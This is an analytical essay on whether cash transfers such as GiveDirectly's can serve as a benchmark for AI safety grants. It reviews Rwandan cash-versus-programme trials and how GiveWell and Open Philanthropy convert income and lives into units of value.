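# Unconditional cash transfers as a benchmark for AI safety spending

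## What a cash benchmark is and what it would have to do for AI safety

Cash benchmarking means judging a programme by whether it achieves more than giving its cost to the recipients in cash. The practice comes from foreign aid, where the recipients are poor households and the programmes supply things such as livestock, food or job training. It might also help a funder decide whether to give $1 million to a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, to a group that campaigns for AI policy, or as cash to poor households in sub-Saharan Africa. There is a good deal of evidence on what the households would do with the money. The fellowship and the policy group might do far more good than the cash, or none, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them with each other, let alone with cash transfers.

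Sums of this size are common in the field. One fund directed over $1 million to work on the risks of frontier AI in six months, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes donors with $100,000 to more than $10 million to give, who each have to build the same picture of the field from scratch. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026, according to rough estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026).

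### Cash transfers and GiveDirectly

An unconditional cash transfer is money given to a person or household with no conditions on how they spend it. Many government schemes attach conditions, such as a check-up at a clinic, but the charity GiveDirectly does not. Economics graduate students founded GiveDirectly, according to MIT News. It began as a private giving circle in 2009 and opened to the public in 2011, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Direct cash transfers for urgent needs*. It has since delivered over $1 billion to more than 2 million people, including $173 million in a recent twelve-month period.

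GiveDirectly's main programme gives about $1,000 to each household in a poor village. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good different programmes do per dollar, describes the process in *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024). Staff choose regions with high poverty and a working mobile phone network. They hold a meeting in each village to explain that the transfer is one-off and unconditional, then go door to door to check households against local residency lists. About a month after registration, each household receives 20 to 30% of the money by mobile phone, and the rest follows a month later. Staff then phone every recipient to check that the money arrived.

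On GiveWell's estimate for Rwanda, a $1 million donation puts $850,000 into people's hands and reaches about 3,300 people, whose consumption rises by roughly three-quarters in the first year. (GiveWell lists this as 850 households, but its own figures of $1,100 per transfer and 4.3 people per household imply nearer 770.)

### The index fund of development

*Show Them the Money* (Blattman and Niehaus 2014) made the best-known case for using cash as a benchmark. Niehaus had co-founded GiveDirectly and was then its president, so he had a stake in the answer. The two economists' complaint was mostly about price. The Indian charity Bandhan spent $331 to get $166 worth of livestock and other assets to a poor family. In Rwanda, a pregnant cow from Heifer International, with training and support, could cost $3,000, enough to give $300 each to ten families. Showing that a family is better off with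 a cow than without one is a weak test of a programme that costs this much.

In Uganda, a Catholic development organisation was giving very poor women a $150 grant, five days of business training and follow-up visits from aid workers, at a total cost of nearly $700 each. Blattman and other researchers helped it measure what happened without the visits. The visits raised the women's profits, so they would have looked worthwhile in an evaluation that compared them with nothing. But they cost more than twice as much as the grant and did far less per dollar than the grant and the training.

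Blattman and Niehaus therefore proposed that cash transfers could be "the index funds of international development". An index fund buys a bundle of shares without paying anyone to pick among them, and investors judge professional fund managers by whether they beat it after fees. Blattman and Niehaus saw a cash transfer as an aid project without active management. On this view, aid workers who choose goats or training courses for the poor are the active managers, and they should have to show that their choices add more than they cost.

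The analogy holds less well according to a reply on the World Bank's blog *Let's Talk Development*. A programme that beats cash may still be worse than some third option, so comparing it only with cash does not show that it is the best use of the money. In the reply's account, the distinctive value of cash is that recipients decide how to spend it, and what they buy is evidence of what they value. The objection about third options seems right, and it means that beating any benchmark is only a minimum requirement.

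### Three jobs that come apart

An investor can use an index fund as a standard for a fund manager to beat, as a scale for stating how well the manager did ("two points above the index"), and as a place to leave money when no manager looks worth the fee. An aid funder can use cash transfers in the same three ways, but the phrase "cash benchmark" tends to obscure the differences between them.

1. Cash as a rival programme in an experiment. Researchers give some people the programme and others a cost-equivalent transfer, meaning one that costs the funder the same per person reached, delivery costs included. They then measure the same outcomes in both groups. This only works for outcomes that cash in a household's hands can change.

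2. Cash as a unit for expressing value. An evaluator estimates the good done by a dollar of cash and states the value of everything else as a multiple of it. Nobody has to run a joint experiment, but the evaluator needs some way of putting different outcomes on one scale.

3. Cash as the default option, the use of money a funder falls back on when no proposal beats it. This takes an organisation that stands ready to accept the money and spend it well. It does not take a precise estimate of how well.

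Development funders already use cash as a point of comparison without committing to fund it. USAID, then the US government's aid agency, tested a nutrition programme in Rwanda against cash. *Committing to Cost-Effectiveness*, a note from the think tank Center for Global Development (CGD), pointed out that such tests did not commit the agency to handing out cash. GiveWell still measures cost-effectiveness in multiples of a benchmark derived from an old estimate of cash, but it does not treat cash as good enough to fund by default. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) estimates that the standard transfer is three to four times as cost-effective as that benchmark, while the bar for programmes that raise incomes is six times.

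Separating these uses of the benchmark also resolves an apparent disagreement about public goods, such as disease control, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Blattman and Niehaus predicted that aid for public goods would be the most likely to outperform cash. A parent deciding whether to buy a vaccine has little reason to consider the neighbours' lower risk of infection, so a funder can do more good by subsidising the vaccine than by giving cash. But USAID's *Cash Benchmarking* (2020) called the comparison irrelevant for "systems level programs" such as vaccination campaigns and economic policy reform, and CGD also called public goods poor candidates. Both positions can be right. Transfers to households will not change a country's regulations, so an experiment comparing regulatory reform with cash would have nothing useful to measure. An evaluator can still estimate the value of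 the new regulations in units of cash, and it may be many times the value of giving the same money to households.

Most AI safety work produces a public good in this sense. Giving cash to households in Malawi will not make an AI system safer, so cash cannot be a rival on that outcome. A narrower experiment could offer some applicants a fellowship and others its cost in cash, but it would compare two ways of helping researchers without showing whether either reduced any risk. Cash might still work as a unit or a default, since each of the three roles could succeed or fail independently.

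### Why cash suits these jobs

Half as much money for cash transfers pays roughly half as many households, and the last transfer does about as much good as the first. This is seldom true of grants to people and projects. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* warns that, among the AI safety projects it considers, a researcher who does good work with $100,000 might have no productive use for millions.

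Cash transfers can also absorb large sums, which is the most important quality in a default. In *From proven to fit for purpose*, GiveDirectly offered to take an extra $250 million or more within a year, when it expected to deliver $90 million in lump sums in 2025. Its *What happens to your donation?* sets a target capacity of $5 billion a year by 2028 and counts 150 million people in extreme poverty in the seven countries where it works. These are a charity's claims about its own need for money. Its chief executive is more frank about the difficulties in *The Absorption Problem* (2026). Opening a new country takes one to two years. In Uganda, a rumour that the charity was buying votes shut down its work, and recovery took two years. The chief executive writes that the jump in annual delivery from $40 million to about $250 million in 2020 "nearly broke us". Even so, the Against Malaria Foundation,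 which the chief executive praises in the same essay, deploys only $100 million to $150 million a year, and is limited as much by the supply of suitable places and seasons for bednets as by money.

Cash is cheap to deliver. GiveDirectly reports that 87% of a gift made through its website reaches recipients as cash, against 56% for an average humanitarian food programme, though it accounts for fundraising separately. Researchers have also measured the effects of cash in many randomised trials, and it needs such evidence to serve as either a rival or a unit. Its value is still uncertain, however. About a third of the benefit in GiveWell's estimate for Rwanda consists of gains to neighbours who received nothing, and that part relies on one study in Kenya whose result GiveWell found surprisingly large and adjusted downward. GiveWell's overall estimate more than tripled in 2024, mainly because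 of new evidence of this kind. Any unit based on cash has to allow for such changes in its estimated value.

A cash transfer is very probably beneficial, though that doesn't make it the best thing to fund. In a very hard test case, Blattman and a team of researchers gave $200 each to drug users and petty criminals in the slums of Liberia, who spent most of the money on basic necessities or small businesses. In the trials Blattman and Niehaus reviewed, recipients worked at least as many hours as before. GiveDirectly's *2025 Risk & Ethics Report* (2026) names fraud, abuse and threats to safety among the risks its transfers create, but harm on the scale of the whole programme looks unlikely. Campaigning carries more risk of harm on that scale. *The Absorption Problem* draws on two decades of political and corporate campaigns to argue that large spending often provokes organised opposition and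 turns neutral bystanders into partisans.

Finally, recipients spend the money as they choose, so the funder does not have to know whether a family needs a roof, a goat or school fees. AI safety has no obvious counterpart to this. A lower risk of catastrophe would benefit nearly everyone alive and many people not yet born, but none of them can buy a share of that reduction with a $1,000 transfer.

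### What the AI safety money would buy

An AI safety intervention is any funded work meant to reduce the chance or severity of serious harm from AI.

MATS runs a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Fellows receive a stipend of $6,400 a month, up to $16,000 a month in computing on the technical tracks, and housing, meals and travel. At the maximum computing budget, $1 million would cover stipends and computing for about 16 fellows. MATS has 631 alumni, and it reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security.

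ControlAI, a policy campaign group, was seeking $1 million in mid-2026. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), a post from the forecasting company FutureSearch, used an AI forecaster to estimate what the money would change. It estimated that the full amount would raise the chance from 39% to 70% that 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States would appear on the group's campaign statements by the end of 2028.

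Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems, was asking for $1.96 million. The same forecaster estimated that the gift would raise the chance of two leading AI companies or government safety institutes documenting their use of those tools in official evaluations from 21% to 31%.

These figures count careers, signatures and uses of a tool. Donors to any of the three presumably care about a more distant outcome, and for many that is preventing existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Plenty of AI safety work also targets harms that a society could recover from. Small changes in existential risk are usually measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a fall from 5% to 4.99% is one basis point. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates in roughly this form, ideally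 alongside GiveWell's top charities. One example was a $10 million donation that cuts extinction risk from AI by 0.01 to 0.1% by 2035, which is one to ten basis points if those are percentage points. The example illustrated the format and was not an estimate of what any organisation achieves.

### What funders do now

No funder is publicly known to compare AI safety grants with cash transfers. Michael Dickens, who builds cost-effectiveness models, told Trazzi that AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell. He said the estimates Trazzi wanted would rest on made-up inputs that readers would disagree about widely, and that different inputs would produce radically different results. He still thought people should make more such estimates. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, replied that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs somewhat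 from GiveWell's.

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), by a former member of Coefficient Giving's staff, describes a grantmaking process that relies mostly on judgement. A grantmaker reads a proposal, investigates the plan and the people, may change the budget, and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. Hazell guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work for AI safety.

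The nearest thing to a benchmark is in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), by Zach, a donation adviser. Zach thinks in multiples of a funding bar, the lowest estimated cost-effectiveness at which a funder will make a grant. By this measure, moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one ten times as good creates $9 million of value. Zach puts numbers on everything but knows of nobody outside the team who does, and thinks most people are right not to because their rough calculations are often worse than their intuition. Zach suggests that they compare each new proposal with a few familiar grants of known standing. Both methods rank grants without reference to poor households. To convert "ten times the bar" into a multiple of cash, someone would first have to estimate how much good a dollar spent at the bar does compared with a dollar given as cash.

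## How programmes are tested against cash of equal cost

Researchers testing a programme against cash must choose the size of the transfer before the programme begins. They will not know the programme's cost per person until it ends, because budgets overrun and some intended participants never turn up. If the transfer turns out to be a third larger than that cost, better results from cash may only show that more money does more good.

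In *Cash versus Kind*, the economists McIntosh and Zeitlin (2023) worked out a way round this problem and applied it to a child nutrition programme in Rwanda. They gave transfers of different sizes in different villages. Once the final accounts showed what the programme had cost, they used regression to estimate the effect of a transfer of exactly that cost. They also used the method on a training programme for young Rwandans. USAID paid for both programmes and helped to pay for both trials.

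### The method, step by step

In the nutrition trial, Catholic Relief Services ran the nutrition programme, called Gikuriro ("well-growing child"), and GiveDirectly ran the transfers. The two organisations first had to agree on whom to help. They chose households with a child listed as malnourished in government records, and households in the two poorest official categories with a child under five or a pregnant or breastfeeding woman. A survey firm found the eligible households and gave both organisations their names in the same way. If each organisation had picked its own recipients, any difference in results might have come from differences between the recipients rather than between the programmes.

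The researchers then forecast that Gikuriro would cost $119 per household, counting everything USAID would pay for, including transport, offices and a share of the charity's headquarters. Gikuriro could spread its fixed costs over 56,127 households in eight districts, while GiveDirectly worked on a much smaller scale, so the researchers asked GiveDirectly what its costs would be if it ran a programme of the same size. This seems fair, but it means that GiveDirectly's cost figures are for a hypothetical national programme.

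The researchers then randomly assigned 248 villages: 74 to Gikuriro, 74 to receive nothing during the trial, and 100 to cash. Households in the cash villages received an average of $41, $84, $117 or $532, depending on the village. With GiveDirectly's expenses added, the three smaller amounts ranged from below to above the forecast cost of Gikuriro. GiveDirectly chose the largest amount because it expected that amount to do the most good per dollar.

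Gikuriro turned out to cost $142 for each household it treated. But the trial compared all the eligible households in each group, whether or not they took up the offer, because households that accept help may differ from those that don't. The cost therefore had to be averaged over all eligible households too. About 80% of them took part in Gikuriro, and each one that didn't still cost the programme roughly 40% as much as a treated household. That makes the cost per eligible household about $142 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4), which is $125 with these rounded figures and $124 with the exact ones. The same kind of adjustment lowers the cost of the large transfer from $567 to $517. People quote both sets of figures, but the summary of McIntosh and Zeitlin's (2024) article in *The Economic Journal* uses $124.

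The last step is the regression. Without the adjustments for each household's starting point, it looks like this:

outcome = control level + *a* × (any help) + *b* × (programme) + *c* × (cost difference)

"Any help" is 1 for households in the Gikuriro and cash villages and 0 for the rest. "Programme" is 1 only in the Gikuriro villages. "Cost difference" is the cost of a cash village's transfer minus $124, and it is zero in all other villages. The effect of a transfer that costs exactly $124 is therefore *a*. The effect of Gikuriro is *a* + *b*, so *b* is the difference between the programme's effect and that of cash of equal cost. Each extra dollar of cash adds *c* to the effect. On a graph, this is the same as drawing a straight line through the results for the four transfer sizes and comparing its height at $124 with the result for Gikuriro.

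The straight line is an assumption, so McIntosh and Zeitlin also tried curves and reran the comparison with each transfer size left out in turn. All but one of the significant differences held up in at least five of the six alternatives. The choice of line matters little in this trial because one of the small transfers ended up costing $121 per eligible household, very close to the target.

Dividing each programme's benefits by its cost and comparing the ratios is simpler, but it assumes that benefits scale with spending. A programme that costs $500 per household often could not do the same total good by treating four times as many households at $125 each. The ratios can also favour the cheapest programme. The $41 transfer had the best ratio on four of the five outcomes that McIntosh and Zeitlin plotted, although most of the differences between ratios were too uncertain to support strong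 conclusions. The ratio is still the right figure for a funder who is happy to help more people with less each, while the equal-cost comparison suits one who has already decided whom to help and how much to spend on each person.

### The nutrition trial

Gikuriro combined lessons in nutrition and hygiene with savings groups and farming schools, which handed out seed and small livestock. A household that took part in everything received about $70 worth of training and materials, only $5 of it in materials. The cash was not quite neutral, because GiveDirectly gave recipients a flyer about the importance of child nutrition. The researchers concede that recipients may also have felt more pressure to spend on their children than they would have in a country with less powerful local officials.

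Thirteen months after the first survey, households in the Gikuriro villages had about twice the savings of those in the control villages. Neither the programme nor the small cash transfers had a detectable effect on consumption, wealth, diet, anaemia or children's growth. Households that received the small transfers mostly paid off debts and bought assets. The regression estimates that cash of equal cost would have cut debt by 73% and raised the value of productive assets by 30%, and that consumption under Gikuriro was about 19% lower than it would have been with cash.

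The $532 transfer did much more. Households added about half a food group to a diet that averaged just under five, and children's height for their age rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Two of the 1,200 children in these villages died, compared with 13 of 2,596 in the control villages. These results are encouraging but fragile. The gains in growth were only marginally significant even before correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The children in these villages were also bigger to begin with, so the analysis had to adjust for that. A few more deaths would have changed the mortality result.

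The trial had no expensive version of Gikuriro to compare with the $532 transfer, so this result does not show that cash works better than nutrition programmes. A related programme in neighbouring Burundi, which McIntosh and Zeitlin describe as highly effective, cost between $676 and $766 per beneficiary. In their view, neither approach can do much for malnourished children within a year at around $140 per household.

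### The training trial

*Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce Readiness Program* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2020) compared cash with a training programme called Huguka Dukore ("get trained and let's work"). The programme offered young people three ten-week courses, on workplace skills, starting a business and a trade such as tailoring, often followed by an apprenticeship. The 1,848 people in the trial were poor, underemployed and already signed up for the training. Public lotteries assigned them to one of five groups: training, a cash transfer in one of three sizes, a larger cash transfer, training and cash together, or nothing.

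| Group | People | Cash received | Final cost to USAID per person in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 488 | – | – |
| Training | 485 | – | $332 |
| Cash, lower | 161 | $317 | $394 |
| Cash, middle | 168 | $411 | $491 |
| Cash, upper | 165 | $503 | $590 |
| Larger cash | 178 | $750 | $847 |
| Training and middle cash | 203 | $411 | $840 |

The researchers had expected the training to cost $464 per participant, but it cost $388. About 14% of the training group never enrolled, and USAID paid nothing for them, so the cost per study subject fell to $332. That was 16% less than the cheapest transfer in the trial, so the researchers had to extrapolate their regression to estimate the effect of an equally expensive transfer. At that cost, GiveDirectly would have delivered about $255.

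This may not matter much, because McIntosh and Zeitlin could not detect any difference between the effects of larger and smaller transfers across 17 outcomes. The line is therefore nearly flat, and moving along it changes little. But a transfer of nothing has no effect, so the benefits must start to fall somewhere below $394, and nobody in the trial received an amount that would show where. They suggest that future trials use a wider range of transfer sizes.

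The low cost of the training also depends on an accounting choice. Much of the early budget went on writing the curriculum and training the instructors, and the researchers spread that spending over everyone the programme would reach in five years. If they had charged more of it to the first trainees, the equal-cost cash transfer would have been larger.

Eighteen months after the first survey, trainees worked nearly three hours a week more than the control group, had more savings and owned more than twice as much in productive assets. Cash of equal cost did significantly better than the training on income, productive assets, livestock, the recipients' own consumption and their life satisfaction. The training did better only on business knowledge, by about half a standard deviation, in a test the researchers based on the training's curriculum. Neither the training nor the cash raised the share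 of people in work.

Giving people both did not help much either. The combination cost about as much as the $750 transfer, and its effects were no larger than the separate effects added together. Its effects on working hours and life satisfaction were smaller than that sum.

Cash's lead had mostly gone by the next survey, three and a half years after the transfers. *Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2022) reports that the effects of both programmes had faded by about half, and that business knowledge was the only outcome on which they still differed significantly at equal cost. This doesn't show that the programmes are equally good, since a gap between two shrinking effects becomes harder to detect. The estimates still favour cash on assets and consumption, and training on working hours and debt. The pandemic also makes the result hard to generalise.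 Rwanda enforced three lockdowns between the surveys, and the control group lost 63% of the value of its productive assets.

The follow-up results are discouraging for cash as well as for training. McIntosh and Zeitlin estimated that the extra business profits of people who had received $503 added up to $463 over about five and a half years, less than the original transfer. They admit that this estimate relies on a heroic extrapolation. Even the most expensive options in the trial had not meaningfully reduced poverty as measured by consumption. Matching cash was therefore not a very demanding standard for this group.

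### Choosing between savings and consumption

After both trials, the funder still had to choose between different kinds of benefit. McIntosh and Zeitlin calculated that, in the nutrition trial, choosing Gikuriro over cash of equal cost meant giving up $28.32 of consumption a month and adding $8.35 of debt, in return for $18.70 more in savings.

Their formula for comparing two programmes multiplies the difference in each outcome by a weight and adds the results. The trial measures the differences, but the funder has to choose the weights, which are a kind of moral weight that sets how much one outcome counts against another. If a dollar of debt cancels a dollar of savings, Gikuriro's net gain is $10.35. The funder would then have to value a dollar saved at nearly three times a dollar consumed to prefer the programme, even if the loss of consumption lasted only one month. Recipients had good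 reason to use cash differently, because the savings groups typically paid about 5% interest a year, while loans cost 22% on average from microfinance lenders and upwards of 60% from informal ones.

These numbers make it hard to justify Gikuriro by its effect on savings. The case for it would have to depend on benefits that the survey missed or that came later.

The dollar amounts are less exact than they look. The 19% gap in consumption has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 35%. Cash alone is also unlikely to have produced a gap of $28 a month, since the largest of the small transfers came to about $10 a month. Consumption in the villages that received small transfers was only about 6% higher than in the control villages, and the true effect could easily be zero. Much of the gap probably comes from the Gikuriro villages, where people seem to have consumed less than in the control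 villages, perhaps by chance.

### When cash should be best for recipients

In principle, cash should do at least as much for recipients as anything else of the same value, because a family with $100 can buy seeds or lessons if it wants them, or something better if it doesn't.

The argument holds only under certain conditions. The seeds and lessons have to be on sale at a price close to what the programme pays, and the family has to know what they are worth. Whoever controls the money has to care about the person the programme aims to help, and be able to resist spending it on things they will regret. The benefits also have to stay within the family, unlike those of a vaccine. McIntosh and Zeitlin list similar ways the argument can fail: missing markets, effects on other people, poor information, impatience, and problems of control over oneself or others. A lower risk of catastrophe from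 AI fails the market condition because no household can buy it.

Several of these conditions may not hold for child nutrition. Small children do not control the household budget, and their parents may not know which foods they need. A funder therefore has a reason to consider something other than cash, but the programme still has to fix the problem. Gikuriro had no detectable effect on health knowledge within the year, so if a lack of knowledge held parents back, the lessons did not fix it in that time.

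In the training trial, the market failure was that trainees could not have bought what they learned. No size of cash transfer had a comparable effect on business knowledge, yet cash recipients did better on income without it. A funder could still prefer the training, believing that the knowledge would benefit trainees later or was worth having for its own sake. After three and a half years, the training had not put them detectably ahead on income or consumption.

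### Objections from within development

Short trials favour cash because recipients can spend it at once. Gikuriro started more slowly and had worked with most households for only eight or nine months by the final survey. Children's growth may take longer than that to respond. McIntosh and Zeitlin accept that this is a serious limitation, but point to a similar programme in Kenya where most of the gains in growth came within the first year. The training trial partly addresses the objection because its follow-up was much longer. Most of the advantage of cash had disappeared by then, but training was not clearly better.

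Comparing people or villages also misses what a programme does for a whole country. Gikuriro invested in local health services, and Huguka Dukore tried to strengthen links between businesses, government and local charities. If the funder pays for this work but the survey can't detect its effects, the programme will look worse than it is. USAID's exemption for systems-level programmes avoids this problem, but it is risky when programmes mix direct help with work on the system, because people running a weak programme have a reason to call it systemic.

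The trials can miss benefits of cash too, such as the gains to neighbours that GiveWell counts. In the training trial, McIntosh and Zeitlin found no sign at the 18-month survey that either programme affected other people in the same village, but their design could not detect effects that spread between villages. Recipients also use cash for many purposes, so a comparison on one outcome, such as children's weight, will tend to undervalue cash.

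Cash is a practical benchmark because it can be given in any amount. Some would say that aid programmes should instead be compared with the best existing one, as new medical treatments usually are. McIntosh and Zeitlin suggest that the best-validated programme against poverty is one from the Bangladeshi charity BRAC, which gives very poor households intensive help for a year. But it costs about $3,700 per household and can't be scaled down to $124 for a comparison. For child nutrition on a small budget, though, McIntosh and Zeitlin recommend looking at school meals or vitamin and mineral supplements.

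They also doubt that cash works as an "index fund", because aid agencies care about many outcomes, whereas investors care about one number. They prefer to see benchmarking as a method that "quantifies tradeoffs rather than picking a winner". This seems right for the nutrition trial but too modest for the training trial, at least at 18 months. By then cash was significantly ahead on five measures of how well people were living, and the training was significantly ahead on one test of the business knowledge it had taught. A funder would have had to value business knowledge very highly to judge the two equal.

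### The practice after USAID

Unusually for a funder, USAID paid to test whether its own programmes could beat cash. Devex reported that the agency had commissioned the training trial from independent researchers. Andrew Zeitlin told Devex that such programmes had a mixed record and attracted a lot of money, so it was worth asking whether they used it well.

USAID, which the US government dismantled in 2025, had supplied these trials with money, running programmes to test, and organisations that agreed to a comparison in which cash might do better. Other funders can still use the method if they can measure the outcome they care about in both groups within a few years, which rules out a trial on AI catastrophe. The method is also likely to be slow. McIntosh and Zeitlin write in *Lessons from a cash benchmarking evaluation* that they spent two and a half years working to design the two Rwandan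 studies. Even then, they could keep the control group in the nutrition trial for only a year, because local governments wanted to extend the programme to everyone.

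## How cash became a unit for comparing unlike outcomes

A trial of bednets against cash could measure the deaths each prevented and the income each added, but not how much extra income makes up for a death. McIntosh and Zeitlin left such weights to the funder. GiveWell has to set the weights itself because it chooses among bednets, vaccines and programmes that raise incomes, and it does not run a trial of each against cash.

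Instead, GiveWell takes the evidence on what a programme achieves compared with doing nothing, converts the results into units of value, and divides by the cost. One unit is the value of doubling one poor person's consumption for a year. A second division, by the value of a dollar of cash, gives the multiple:

multiple of the benchmark = (units of value ÷ cost) ÷ (units of value per dollar of cash)

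The answer depends on several judgements that no trial can check.

### Putting a value on income

GiveWell and Coefficient Giving both assume logarithmic utility, which means that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of wellbeing. A farmer who goes from $300 to $600 a year gains as much as an engineer who goes from $60,000 to $120,000. GiveWell counts a doubling of consumption as 1 unit of value. Because a doubling raises the natural logarithm of consumption by 0.693, GiveWell multiplies any increase in the logarithm by 1.44 to convert it to these units.

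In GiveWell's estimate for Kenya, the average recipient starts with consumption of $652 a year and consumes $278 more in the first year after the transfer. That raises the logarithm of consumption by 0.36, which is worth 0.51 units. A $1 million donation reaches 4,079 people, so the first year's gains total about 2,090 units.

Under this assumption, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. Small gains are also worth more per dollar than large ones. Giving $300 to one person who lives on $300 a year produces one unit of value, while giving $1 each to 300 such people produces about 1.44 units.

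Logarithmic utility is a convenient simplification with some support from surveys of life satisfaction. There are credible arguments both that it gives too much weight to income at the high end and that it gives too little. The choice of utility function matters most when an evaluator compares people at opposite ends of the world's income distribution, as Coefficient Giving does.

### Putting a value on lives

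GiveWell (2025) uses moral weights of 84 units for averting a newborn's death, 134 for a five-year-old's, 86 for a forty-year-old's and 12 for the death of someone over 80. Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability has a weight of 2.3.

GiveWell illustrates the weights with two simplified programmes. One prevents 100 malaria deaths among children at an average age of one. At 127 units per death prevented, it produces 12,700 units. The other corrects clubfoot in 100 children. GiveWell treats the condition as 23.7% as bad as death and assumes that the benefit lasts 50 years, so the programme produces 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units. If the malaria programme cost $500,000, it would produce 0.0254 units per dollar, about 8.5 times a benchmark of 0.003. The clubfoot programme would produce as many units per dollar if treatment cost about $1,070 per child.

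In early 2019, GiveWell based these weights on its staff's views, which valued averting a child's death at 48 units and an adult's at 85. It then paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask people more like those its grants help. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes a survey of 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. They valued averting a death more highly than GiveWell's staff had, and they preferred to save young children. GiveWell raised both weights to 100, which would have roughly doubled the multiple of a programme that only saved children's lives. It then used a survey of about 70 of its largest donors to vary the weights by age.

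GiveWell says it finds its approach unsatisfactory and describes it as a set of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments. It usually values a life at 100 doublings of income, but uses about 50 when it analyses programmes that aim to raise incomes. At the lower rate, a purely life-saving programme would look half as good relative to cash.

### Where "100x" came from

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, used a dollar given to an average American as its unit because many of its grants aimed to improve US policy. It then asked how much more good the same dollar would do as a cash transfer to a poor person.

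The inputs appear in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, a post from 2019. Average income in the United States was about $34,000 a year. GiveDirectly's recipients lived on $0.79 a day, or about $290 a year, and overhead took about 10% of each donation. Under logarithmic utility:

value of a dollar of cash = (American income ÷ recipient's income) × share delivered

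= ($34,000 ÷ $290) × 0.9 ≈ 106

$34,000 could double one American's income for a year or, after overhead, the incomes of about 106 cash transfer recipients. Open Philanthropy rounded this to 100. A campaign to raise American incomes therefore had to add $100 of income for every $1 it cost to match cash transfers.

The ratio compares doubling one person's income with doubling another's. A policy reform is more likely to raise many people's incomes slightly, and small gains are worth 1.44 times as much per dollar as a doubling. Compared with such a reform, the figure for cash would be about 73. This correction is modest for a calculation that Open Philanthropy itself called vulnerable to large mistakes. It is more certain that money goes much further among the very poor.

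In a later technical update, Open Philanthropy defined its unit as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 and revised the value it put on health. It had previously valued a year of healthy life at $50,000, a figure that appealed partly because it reproduced GiveWell's results. Charities that saved a healthy year for about $50 came out at 1,000x, or ten times cash, and GiveWell also rated them at ten times cash.

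Open Philanthropy then doubled the figure to $100,000. The available estimates varied widely. One study implied that people in rural Bangladesh valued a year of life at about 62% of a year's income, while another in China implied about seven times a year's income. The IDinsight survey pointed to between 2.1 and 3.8 times. Open Philanthropy settled on the equivalent of two years' income and admitted that any choice would be fairly arbitrary. It chose that value partly to stay close to GiveWell, which is part of the reason the two organisations' scales agree.

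### GiveWell's benchmark in market dollars

According to GiveWell (2026), a dollar of cash produces about 0.003 units of value. The figure comes from the cost of doubling the consumption of someone living on $2.15 a day, which was the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell set the benchmark. But $2.15 a day is $785 a year, and at $785 per unit, a dollar would produce only 0.0013 units.

The discrepancy arises because the $2.15 is in 2017 purchasing-power dollars, which measure what money can buy at American prices. Many goods are cheaper in poor countries, so a dollar changed into local currency buys more. In its figures for Kenya, GiveWell treats a transfer of $865 in market dollars as worth $2,049 in purchasing power, a rate of 2.37 to 1. At that rate, $785 of purchasing power costs about $331, and 1 ÷ 331 is 0.003.

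At the rates for the other four countries in the programme, a doubling would cost between $265 and $281. GiveWell estimates that $1 million produces about 11,000 units in Rwanda, a multiple of 3.3, which implies a cost of about $300 per doubling, or 0.0033 units per dollar.

Until recently, the benchmark described a real programme. It now describes a hypothetical cash transfer that costs nothing to deliver and raises consumption for one year, with no health gains and no effect on neighbours.

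### How the yardstick separated from the programme

GiveWell used to state its results in multiples of "cash", meaning GiveDirectly's main programme. In 2024 it raised its estimate for that programme three- to fourfold. According to GiveDirectly, almost half of the increase came from evidence about neighbours who received nothing. GiveWell had previously assumed that they ended up slightly worse off. It also concluded that the gains to recipients lasted longer than it had thought, that recipients outside Kenya were poorer, and that the transfers prevented some deaths.

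*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) provides most of the evidence on neighbours. A trial that compares recipients with people nearby will miss any benefit that reaches both groups. To capture such benefits, the researchers varied how much money went into whole areas. They grouped 653 villages in western Kenya into 68 areas, then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in some areas and one-third in others. In each chosen village, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof, which was roughly a third of all households and over 10,500 in total. In the twelve months when the most money was given, the transfers equalled about 16% of the chosen villages' annual economic output.

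Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more as a result, a gain about equal in dollars to the recipients'. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Local businesses sold much more with little extra investment, and Egger and colleagues suggest that many had been partly idle. The average non-farm business saw 1.9 customers an hour, so a mill owner could grind more grain without buying another mill.

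"General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers" estimates that each dollar transferred raised local output by $2.52, with a standard error of 1.39, too large to rule out a gain of only $1 at the usual significance level. Most of the neighbours' gains went to households too well off to qualify for the transfer, and under logarithmic utility an extra dollar adds less to their welfare. Niehaus, a co-founder of GiveDirectly, co-wrote the paper, although the team filed its analysis plans in advance.

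GiveWell reduced the effect on neighbours by 40% because of doubts about the result. It took off a further 20% in Kenya, and 25 to 30% in the other countries because it expects a smaller effect in poorer and more remote places. The researchers behind the Kenyan study predict the opposite for remote places, and GiveWell is helping to fund a trial in Malawi that may show which prediction is right. Without the discounts, GiveWell would put the programme at four to six times the old estimate.

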